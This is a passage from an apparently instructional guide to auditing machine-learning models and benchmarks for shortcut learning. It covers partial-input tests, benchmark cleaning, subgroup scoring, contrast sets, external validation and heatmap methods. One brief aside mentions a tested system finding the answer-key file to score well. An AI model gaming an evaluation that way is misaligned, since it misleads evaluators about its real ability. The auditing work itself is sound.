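| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
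| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Every model still scores far above chance without images, so the main finding holds, but the models keep a smaller share of their performance than the headline suggests. The figures also contradict the paper's claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

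### Why models score lower when told to guess

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 without the image on three of the benchmarks, using two versions of the prompt. One was unchanged, and the other added that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the added text on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

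They suggest that a model told the image is missing answers cautiously, from what the question states, while one that answers as if it had an image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They have not identified the mechanism, and they compared the two conditions in only one model. The added instruction also told the model to write down the reason for its answer, which could have contributed to the difference.

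Some benchmark designers have used "guess" prompts to find and delete questions that don't need an image, and they may have missed many. An auditor should remove only the image and keep the wording of the normal test, including the benchmark's name if it appears there, since naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. It is also worth running the "guess" version, because a shortcut may appear under only one of the two prompts.

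The auditor should count refusals separately, because asking for the missing X-ray is the right response but earns no points, and the low score would make the benchmark look sounder than it is. Instead of omitting the image, the auditor can supply an invalid one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses blank images, wrong images from the same field and images from unrelated fields. A wrong X-ray keeps the input looking normal, but it can mislead the model and push its score below chance.

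### Deleting the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for repairing a benchmark. Each model first answers every question without the image. The researchers then delete any question that at least one model got right, and test all the models on the rest with images. They can also train a text-only model and delete the questions it can answer, but Asadi and colleagues did not use this optional step in their own test. The table shows accuracy before and after cleaning.

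| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on the first two benchmarks. After cleaning, they were one or two points apart, which is within the margin of error for about 500 questions. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative than the new ranking.

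B-Clean's biggest weakness is that it deletes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If a benchmark has four options per question and no shortcuts, and three models guess independently, the probability that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.75³, so B-Clean would delete about 58% of the questions. With ten models it would delete 94%. The share deleted is therefore a poor measure of how flawed a benchmark was.

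Cleaning also changes what a score means. The remaining questions are those that every model got wrong without the image. If a model can't interpret an image and falls back on the answer it would have given without one, it will nearly always be wrong, and it can score below chance. This may be why GPT-5.1 got 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where guessing among five options would get 20%. The scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge.

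Deleting easy questions can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave mostly entailed or neutral sentences with that word, so it would still help to predict the label. They suggest balancing a cue across the labels instead, for example by adding entailed and neutral sentences that contain "no". Cleaning also fell short in GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag questions selected to reduce the success of models that see only the options. Prompted models did do worse on it, but a model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original.

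### Data analysis without the data

The same test works for tasks that come with files. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that work in steps using tools such as a command line. Each task supplies data files and a question that the agent is meant to answer by writing and running code.

When the researchers withheld the files, average performance fell by 86.8% on the DAEval benchmark, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. Nie and colleagues list contamination, pattern matching and knowledge of the subject as possible explanations. For instance, if a task supplies a medical table and asks whether smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, an agent can answer correctly without opening the table.

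To filter existing benchmarks for their own collection, they ran five leading models without the files and removed a task if at least three of them solved it. This rule is less sensitive to luck than B-Clean's, since five models guessing independently among four options would produce three or more correct answers on about 10% of questions. But it keeps a task that one or two models can solve without the files, and an auditor assessing one of those models would want to exclude that task.

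### Shuffling the labels

A high partial-input score could also come from a fault in the pipeline. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis, the contamination check described earlier, can help to distinguish such a fault from a real cue in the text. If a hypothesis-only model still beats the baseline after the shuffle, the words in the hypotheses can't be the reason. The developer may have used the test labels to choose which words to count, or the scoring program may be comparing the answer key with itself. If the score falls to the baseline, a real cue is more likely.

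The score will rarely fall exactly to chance. With 1,000 test cases and a 25% chance of guessing each one, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 27% is unremarkable and one of 32% needs explaining. Repeating the shuffle 99 times shows the spread directly. By luck alone, the real score would be higher than all 99 shuffled scores about 1 time in 100.

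An auditor can shuffle the answer key to test a finished language model or agent without retraining it. A system that works from the questions will then score about as well as if it had guessed, but one that has found the file with the key will still score well.

Shuffling can't replace a partial-input test, since it also breaks the link between "nobody" and contradiction. The two are most useful together.

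### A shortcut in the data is not always a shortcut in the model

If a model can answer from part of the input, a shortcut exists, but another model that receives the whole input may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test cases into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models trained on full pairs classified 93.4% of the easy cases correctly and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, although the hard cases could also be harder for other reasons.

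Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took cases that a simple or hypothesis-only model had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," they changed the premise from the girl walking an ox in a green field to her riding it through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

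A model trained on full pairs averaged 73% on the rewritten SNLI cases, compared with 91% on the ordinary test, so it was using the premises. But it got only 42% on cases where the label changed from neutral to entailment. The two studies are compatible, since a model can use the premise and still rely on cues in the hypothesis when the premise is hard to interpret.

It is difficult to tell from a single answer whether a model used an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each response with the same model's response without the image, and treats a close match as a sign of a mirage. A match is only a rough indicator. If a model correctly guesses "fracture" without the X-ray and correctly sees a fracture with it, the responses may match even though the model used the image the second time.

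### Shortcuts that combine inputs

A low partial-input score doesn't show that a data set is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. These are three of the nine combinations they used:

| Word in the premise | Word in the hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Entailment |
| A | F | Contradiction |
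| A | D | Neutral |

The word A appears with every label, so it doesn't predict the label on its own. In the full set of nine, the same is true of each word in the hypotheses. A model given only one sentence can't use the code, but a model given both can learn the combinations and get every case right without understanding either sentence.

They then looked for a similar effect in the real data. A hypothesis-only model reached 70.1% accuracy on SNLI. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the cases the first model got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added word was "camera", and the model correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling.

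Not all of that 15% comes from shortcuts. In another example, the added word was "train" and the hypothesis said that a boy was playing with toys, so the word was genuine evidence. But the experiment shows that testing each sentence separately can miss a cue. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because a table with 20 columns has more than a million of them. A shortcut like the one with "camera" is found only if someone thinks to keep that word.

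## Testing on subgroups, altered cases and new sites

A partial-input test can show that a data set contains a shortcut. To find out whether a finished model uses it, an auditor needs cases where the cue doesn't match the target. The existing test set usually contains a few, and scoring them separately takes very little work. If there are none, the auditor can make some by editing test cases. The auditor can also test the model at another site or in live use, where the cue may no longer accompany the target, but this takes the most work.

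### Scoring the exceptions separately

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 950 show an object against its usual background and 50 against an unusual one. A model classifies 98% of the first group correctly and 40% of the second. It therefore gets 931 + 20 = 951 images right, for an overall accuracy of 95.1%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 40%.

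The 40% is much less certain than the 95.1%. With 50 images, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%. The auditor can be sure that the model does far worse on images with unusual backgrounds, but can't tell whether it gets a quarter of them right or half. Halving the margin of error would take 200 such images.

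When an auditor tests many groups, the lowest score will be low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the lowest score will typically be about 82%. The auditor can guard against this by naming the suspect groups before looking at the scores, or by checking a surprising result on new cases.

Each group should be defined by both the cue and the target. If an auditor groups bird pictures by background alone, most pictures with a land background will show landbirds, and a model that relies on the background will score well on them. Its failures become visible only when waterbirds on land are a separate group.

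Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created the Waterbirds data set to study this problem (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They combined photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection, so that waterbirds mostly appeared on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested a training method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Standard training lowers the average error over all cases, while group DRO lowers the average error of whichever group is doing worst. The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with large errors, and uses the weights when it next adjusts the model. The researchers compared group DRO with standard training and with a simpler method that samples every group equally often. The table shows average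 accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Data set | Cue | Standard training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond or dark hair) | Gender | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "never" | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

For all three data sets, a developer who chose by average accuracy would pick standard training, although group DRO is far more accurate on the worst group.

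Group DRO worked well only when training stopped short of a perfect fit. A large neural network can fit every training case, including the exceptions, and then no group has any training error left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO brought no improvement under these conditions. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but in their Waterbirds results worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. To get the larger gains, they stopped training early or penalised large weights. Neither measure helps without group DRO. With early stopping, standard training still averaged 93.8% accuracy on Waterbirds but got only 6.7% of the worst group right.

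These results are now mainly of historical interest, but average scores can still hide failures in newer systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the performance of general-purpose and medical models that take both images and text collapsed on particular findings. The researchers sampled the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group, because a gap between men and women, for example, could otherwise arise from differences in their illnesses. They also repeated their main test on images where a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because the labels in the large public collection came from written reports and nobody had checked them against each image.

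### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Group DRO requires someone to know the cue and record it for every training case. Often nobody has done this, so the auditor must first find the groups.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways to test a model on subgroups. In the first, an expert lists the subgroups that might matter and labels them in the test set. A radiologist did this for a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method can't find a subgroup the expert didn't think of.

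The second method starts by examining a model's errors. A radiologist looked through the errors of a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the collapsed-lung images. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't.

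Patients without drains most need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The drain is also a leaked feature, since doctors insert it after the diagnosis and it would not appear on a new patient's first X-ray. Checking the dates of the inputs could easily miss this leak, because an image has a single date whether or not it shows a treatment.

Reviewers struggle to spot a pattern in the errors when the subgroup is rare, so the third method uses an algorithm to look for patterns. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered all the test images of collapsed lungs by the features that the model had computed from them, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, a difference that a person looking at both would have had a good chance of noticing. The same method achieved little on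 X-rays of bones and joints, where metal hardware, such as screws, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to discard details that don't help predict the label, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If those details cause errors, they may have left little trace in the features that the algorithm clusters. This objection is serious when the problem is poor image quality, but it matters less for shortcuts, because a model that relies on a cue must have kept some trace of it.

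### Changing the cue or the answer

When the test set has too few exceptions, an auditor can change the cue in a case without changing the correct answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks classify as an elephant. A person still sees a cat, because its shape hasn't changed.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) altered chest X-rays to test what a COVID-19 model relied on. Radiographers mark X-rays to show the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the collections that supplied the COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative images. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the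 negative images lowered them. Because any edit might change the model's output, they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect.

A test can instead keep the cue and change the correct answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this with natural language inference models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models assumed entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 cases support this rule and only 261 contradict it.

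Their test, called HANS, has 30,000 pairs of sentences built from 30 templates. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, and each rule gives the right answer in half of its cases. The models they tested included BERT, a leading language model at the time, which scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, where guessing would get 50%, BERT's accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the rule gave the right answer.

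| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that is… | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause or phrase in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

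The two halves have to be scored separately. BERT followed the word-overlap rule quite strictly, but its average across both halves is about 56%, which looks like guessing.

Human scores suggest that the difficulty of the sentences does not fully explain the failures. Three language experts averaged 97%. Paid workers who took a portion of the test averaged 76%, well below the 92% that people from the same population had scored on MultiNLI in an earlier study. But the workers did about equally well where the answer was entailment (75%) and where it wasn't (77%), so they were not following the overlap rule.

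HANS tests for rules that its designers already suspected models of using. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that depends less on guessing those rules. Experts make small edits to ordinary test cases that usually change the correct answer but leave most of the wording, and any cues in it, intact. For example, they turned a negative film review into a positive one by changing it to say that the gags were "hilarious" and that the film connected with its audience. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The experts don't look at a model's answers while editing, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks.

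Gardner and colleagues did this for ten data sets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 took roughly a working week. The researchers also took some of the tests themselves, each answering only cases that someone else had edited. The table shows five of the ten data sets, with the usual performance measure for each.

| Data set | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
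|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who a passage refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a text) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| English grammar (what a phrase attaches to) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |

Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model got every version right. It is nearly always lower than the other two scores, so a low figure doesn't prove much by itself. It helps to compare it with the consistency you would expect if errors on the original and edited versions were independent. For the film reviews, that is 0.938 × 0.842, or 79.0%, close to the actual 77.8%. For the grammar test, it is 0.647 × 0.460, or 29.8%, well above the actual 17.3%. The program had to decide, for instance,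 whether "with" attaches to "ate" or "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". It often gave both versions the same answer, so it got one right and the other wrong.

A contrast set can show that a model is using the wrong rule, but it cannot confirm that the model is using the right one, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. Experts can write only a few of the possible edits, so the test will miss any cue that those edits leave unchanged.

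These scores are for models from 2019 and 2020 and do not show how current language models would do. Rerunning HANS and the contrast sets would not settle this, because both are public and a current model may have memorised them. In Singh's experiment with programming tasks, rewording a task barely reduced the advantage of having seen its answer. An auditor should therefore write new edits that change the correct answer, because a model that recalls the old answer will get the new version wrong.

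### Testing at a new hospital

Testers need some idea of what to change before they can edit a case. External validation, which tests the model on data from another place or a later period, can expose cues that nobody has thought of.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested models on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The results are AUCs.

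| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, than on held-out images from either of the two original hospitals. When Zech and colleagues scored those hospitals separately, it got 0.733 and 0.805. It scored 0.931 only when they pooled the images from both.

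The AUC of 0.931 was too high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set. A network could easily do this. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

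To test this explanation, the researchers created sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. Making pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other raised the score on the pooled test compared with an even division, but did not raise the score in Indiana.

In this case, scoring the model on the two original hospitals as separate subgroups would have revealed the problem to the auditor without data from a new hospital.

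### Why a lower score does not prove a shortcut

A model with no shortcuts can also do worse at a new site if the disease is rarer there. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients at every site. At Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia, 82% of the patients it flagged would have the disease. At Indiana's rate of 1.0%, only 8% would.

AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, but it does depend on how hard the cases are, so a site with milder or more unusual cases will produce a lower AUC. Patients differed between sites, with an average age of 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, as did the equipment and the labels. People labelled the Indiana images by reading the written reports, while programs labelled nearly all the others, so the same X-ray might count as pneumonia at one site and not at another.

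One way to allow for harder cases at a new site is to compare the imported model with one trained there. The Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 at home to 0.717 at NIH, but NIH's own model reached only 0.750 on those patients, so more than half of the drop may be due to harder cases or less accurate labels. The NIH model fell less, from 0.750 at home to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 behind Mount Sinai's own model, which scored 0.802 on the same patients. An auditor who looked only at the size of the drop would therefore have worried about the wrong model. The comparison isn't perfect, because the local model may have learned local shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that networks could also tell which department of Mount Sinai an X-ray came from.

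To test rival explanations, DeGrave and colleagues copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors, whose developers had taken positive images from one source and negatives from another. The 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and the 112,120 negatives came from NIH. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the markers, therefore matched the label perfectly.

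The models did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. (The researchers presumably counted from the chance level, so that a fall in AUC from 1.0 to 0.75 would be a loss of half.) They then checked whether something other than a shortcut could explain the loss:

- Complex models might be more prone to learning irrelevant details, but two simpler models lost just as much.
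- The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients might have had clear lungs. Counting only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19, according to a radiologist, did not close the gap.

Together with the marker experiment, this makes a strong case that the models relied on shortcuts. The drop in score alone would not have.

They also trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. But those models also did well on held-out images and poorly on images from elsewhere. Careful collection can still remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each look for a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. Both cues separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not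 in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such tests can rule out only the cues they check for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that collecting more images doesn't necessarily help.

### When the new site has the same cue

A model that relies on a shortcut can also keep its score at a new site. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates cues that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. The style of a marker is specific to one collection, so its link with the disease will probably not hold at a new hospital. Chest drains are different because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models predicted a collapsed lung with more confidence when there was a drain, in both of the large American X-ray collections it examined. An auditor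 who tested a model from one of these hospitals at the other could get a reassuring score without learning how the model performs on untreated patients.

DeGrave and colleagues found the same problem in their COVID-19 data. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, in images from both old and new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both sites, a model can use sex as a cue at both. Patients with COVID-19 were also positioned differently in the image from those without it, in the same way in both data sets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. That is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and some of the rest probably depended on such cues, but they did not measure how much of it did.

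External validation therefore works best together with tests on subgroups and altered cases. At the new hospital, the auditor should again measure the model's performance separately for patients with and without drains. It also helps to choose the hospital for a suspected difference, such as X-raying patients before treating them, rather than using whichever one is willing to share its data.

### Live use without consequences

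Even data from a new hospital is usually a historical extract, which may contain values that were not available at the time. In silent deployment, a hospital runs the model on live data and records its predictions, but nobody sees them or acts on them. It works as follows:

1. The hospital fixes the version of the model and the threshold for an alert.
2. It connects the model to the same data feed that it would use in practice.
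3. It stores each prediction with the time and the exact inputs.
4. It waits for the outcomes and compares them with the stored predictions.

This is the most direct check for target leakage, because the model can't receive information that doesn't exist yet. It would have exposed the hospital's misleading "consultant" column before anyone acted on a prediction. Hiding the predictions, as two of the three studies of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did, also stops them from influencing the outcome.

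Silent deployment is slow when the outcome is rare. Indiana's 3,807 images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUC of 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. At that rate, a hospital would have to record about 10,000 patients to collect 100 cases. The method also can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, and it won't reveal a cue that the hospital shares with the training data. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs in the live feed come from patients who already have a drain, a model that detects the drain will still have a good average score.

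### Testing again after a repair

When a test exposes a shortcut, the obvious repair is to retrain the model on cases where the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training data. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

The model might have learned only the templates, so they retrained it several times, each time leaving out six of the 30 types of sentence pair and testing it on those. Some of what it learned carried over to the types left out. BERT's accuracy on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", rose from 0% to 100%, although it had not trained on any such pairs.

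Retraining made the model worse on other types of sentence pair. Before retraining, BERT correctly classified every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors". When the new training data left out pairs of this type, its accuracy on them fell to 0%. The data still included many passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, so McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

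A repair can also fail on the group it was meant to help. On MultiNLI, sampling all groups at equal rates lowered average accuracy and reduced worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. The same method succeeded on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a developer who had seen those results might not have checked worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI.

A repaired model therefore needs the whole set of tests again, including tests on the groups where it used to do well. The altered cases that exposed the fault are now development data, so the retest needs new ones, and some should be of types that the retraining did not cover.

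## Examining explanations: heatmaps, internal features and written reasoning

An auditor can alter a cue only once someone suspects it, and an explanation of how the model reached its answer may draw attention to a cue that nobody had thought of. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Studies of internal features examine what a network computes between input and output. Language models can write out their reasoning. To show that the answer depends on a cue, someone still has to change or remove the cue and see whether the answer changes.

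### How relevance reaches the pixels

An image classifier gives each class, such as "horse", a score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides that score among the pixels, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution that neuron *i* in the layer below made to it.

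Suppose a tiny network gives "horse" a score of 10, with 6 coming from neuron A and 4 from neuron B. If pixel 1 supplied three quarters of A's input and pixel 2 the rest, A's relevance of 6 splits into 4.5 for pixel 1 and 1.5 for pixel 2. If the proportions are reversed for B, its relevance of 4 splits into 1 and 3. Pixel 1 ends up with 5.5 and pixel 2 with 4.5, which add up to the original 10. In a real network some contributions are negative, so a pixel can also count against a class.

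Other heatmaps use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared LRP with the gradient in a network that played Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. LRP marked the ball itself, while the gradient was strongest around the ball, where moving it would have changed the network's expected score the most.

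### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

The same researchers used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patterns in each region of an image. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks images) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

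The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, but on some pictures the Fisher vector model's heatmaps marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

The researchers then edited some pictures. After they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The researchers had used the heatmap to find the tag, but they needed the edits to show that it could decide the answer.

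Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and an auditor may happen to look only at pictures without the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a large number of heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and divide the linked heatmaps into clusters.
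4. Pick out the clusters that are clearly separate from the rest and have a person inspect them.

For the Fisher vector model, this produced four clusters of horse pictures. The heatmaps marked a horse and rider in one cluster, and the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event in another. In the remaining two, they marked the tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other.

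The researchers already knew about the tag by then, so SpRAy's result on the neural network is a better test of the method. It found a cue for aeroplanes that they had missed when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square pictures, so they had padded the edges by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. SpRAy separated out the pictures for which the network had relied on this padding, and changing how the pictures were padded strongly affected the network's output.

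Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort pictures into groups for repairing a model. They found that it worked less well when features were complex or when very few pictures broke the correlation, and those few are usually the pictures an auditor most needs to find.

### Testing the watermark story

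The horse tag was both conspicuous and informative, and the heatmaps may have marked it for either reason. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the answer. In a balanced version, half of each had the watermark, and in a third, none did.

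They trained models on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on informative watermarks | Tested on balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative watermarks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of models relied on the watermark. The second group performed equally well regardless of how the watermarks were distributed. If heatmaps reveal what a model has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more strongly for the first group than for the second.

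The heatmaps hardly differed between the three groups of models. The researchers used five heatmap methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study, and measured how much importance each pixel in the watermarked area received compared with the average pixel. When the picture had a watermark, this ratio was about 2 for all three groups, including the models trained without watermarks. It was about 1 when the picture had no watermark. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no information from the models, produced similar maps.

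This is strong evidence that a bright patch on a heatmap doesn't by itself reveal a shortcut, at least for these five methods. It doesn't overturn the finding about the horse tag, because that finding is based on the edited pictures. The test may have somewhat understated how useful the heatmaps are, since Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of each pixel's importance. An auditor would normally want the sign because it indicates whether the watermark counted for "dog" or against it.

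A teaching example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is more favourable to one method that Clark and colleagues did not test. A model was trained to tell cars from cats using pictures in which every car had a small white square in the top left corner. On pictures with the square, the brightest point fell in that corner in 96% of gradient heatmaps and 100% of heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses a later layer of the network. On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM still marked the empty corner 92% of the time and the gradient heatmap 56%. Those marks are more likely to come from the model's training than from the corner being conspicuous, since it was empty. Readers of the textbook know that the corner matters, but an auditor who didn't know might dismiss the marks as an error in the heatmap.

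### Cues that nobody has mentioned

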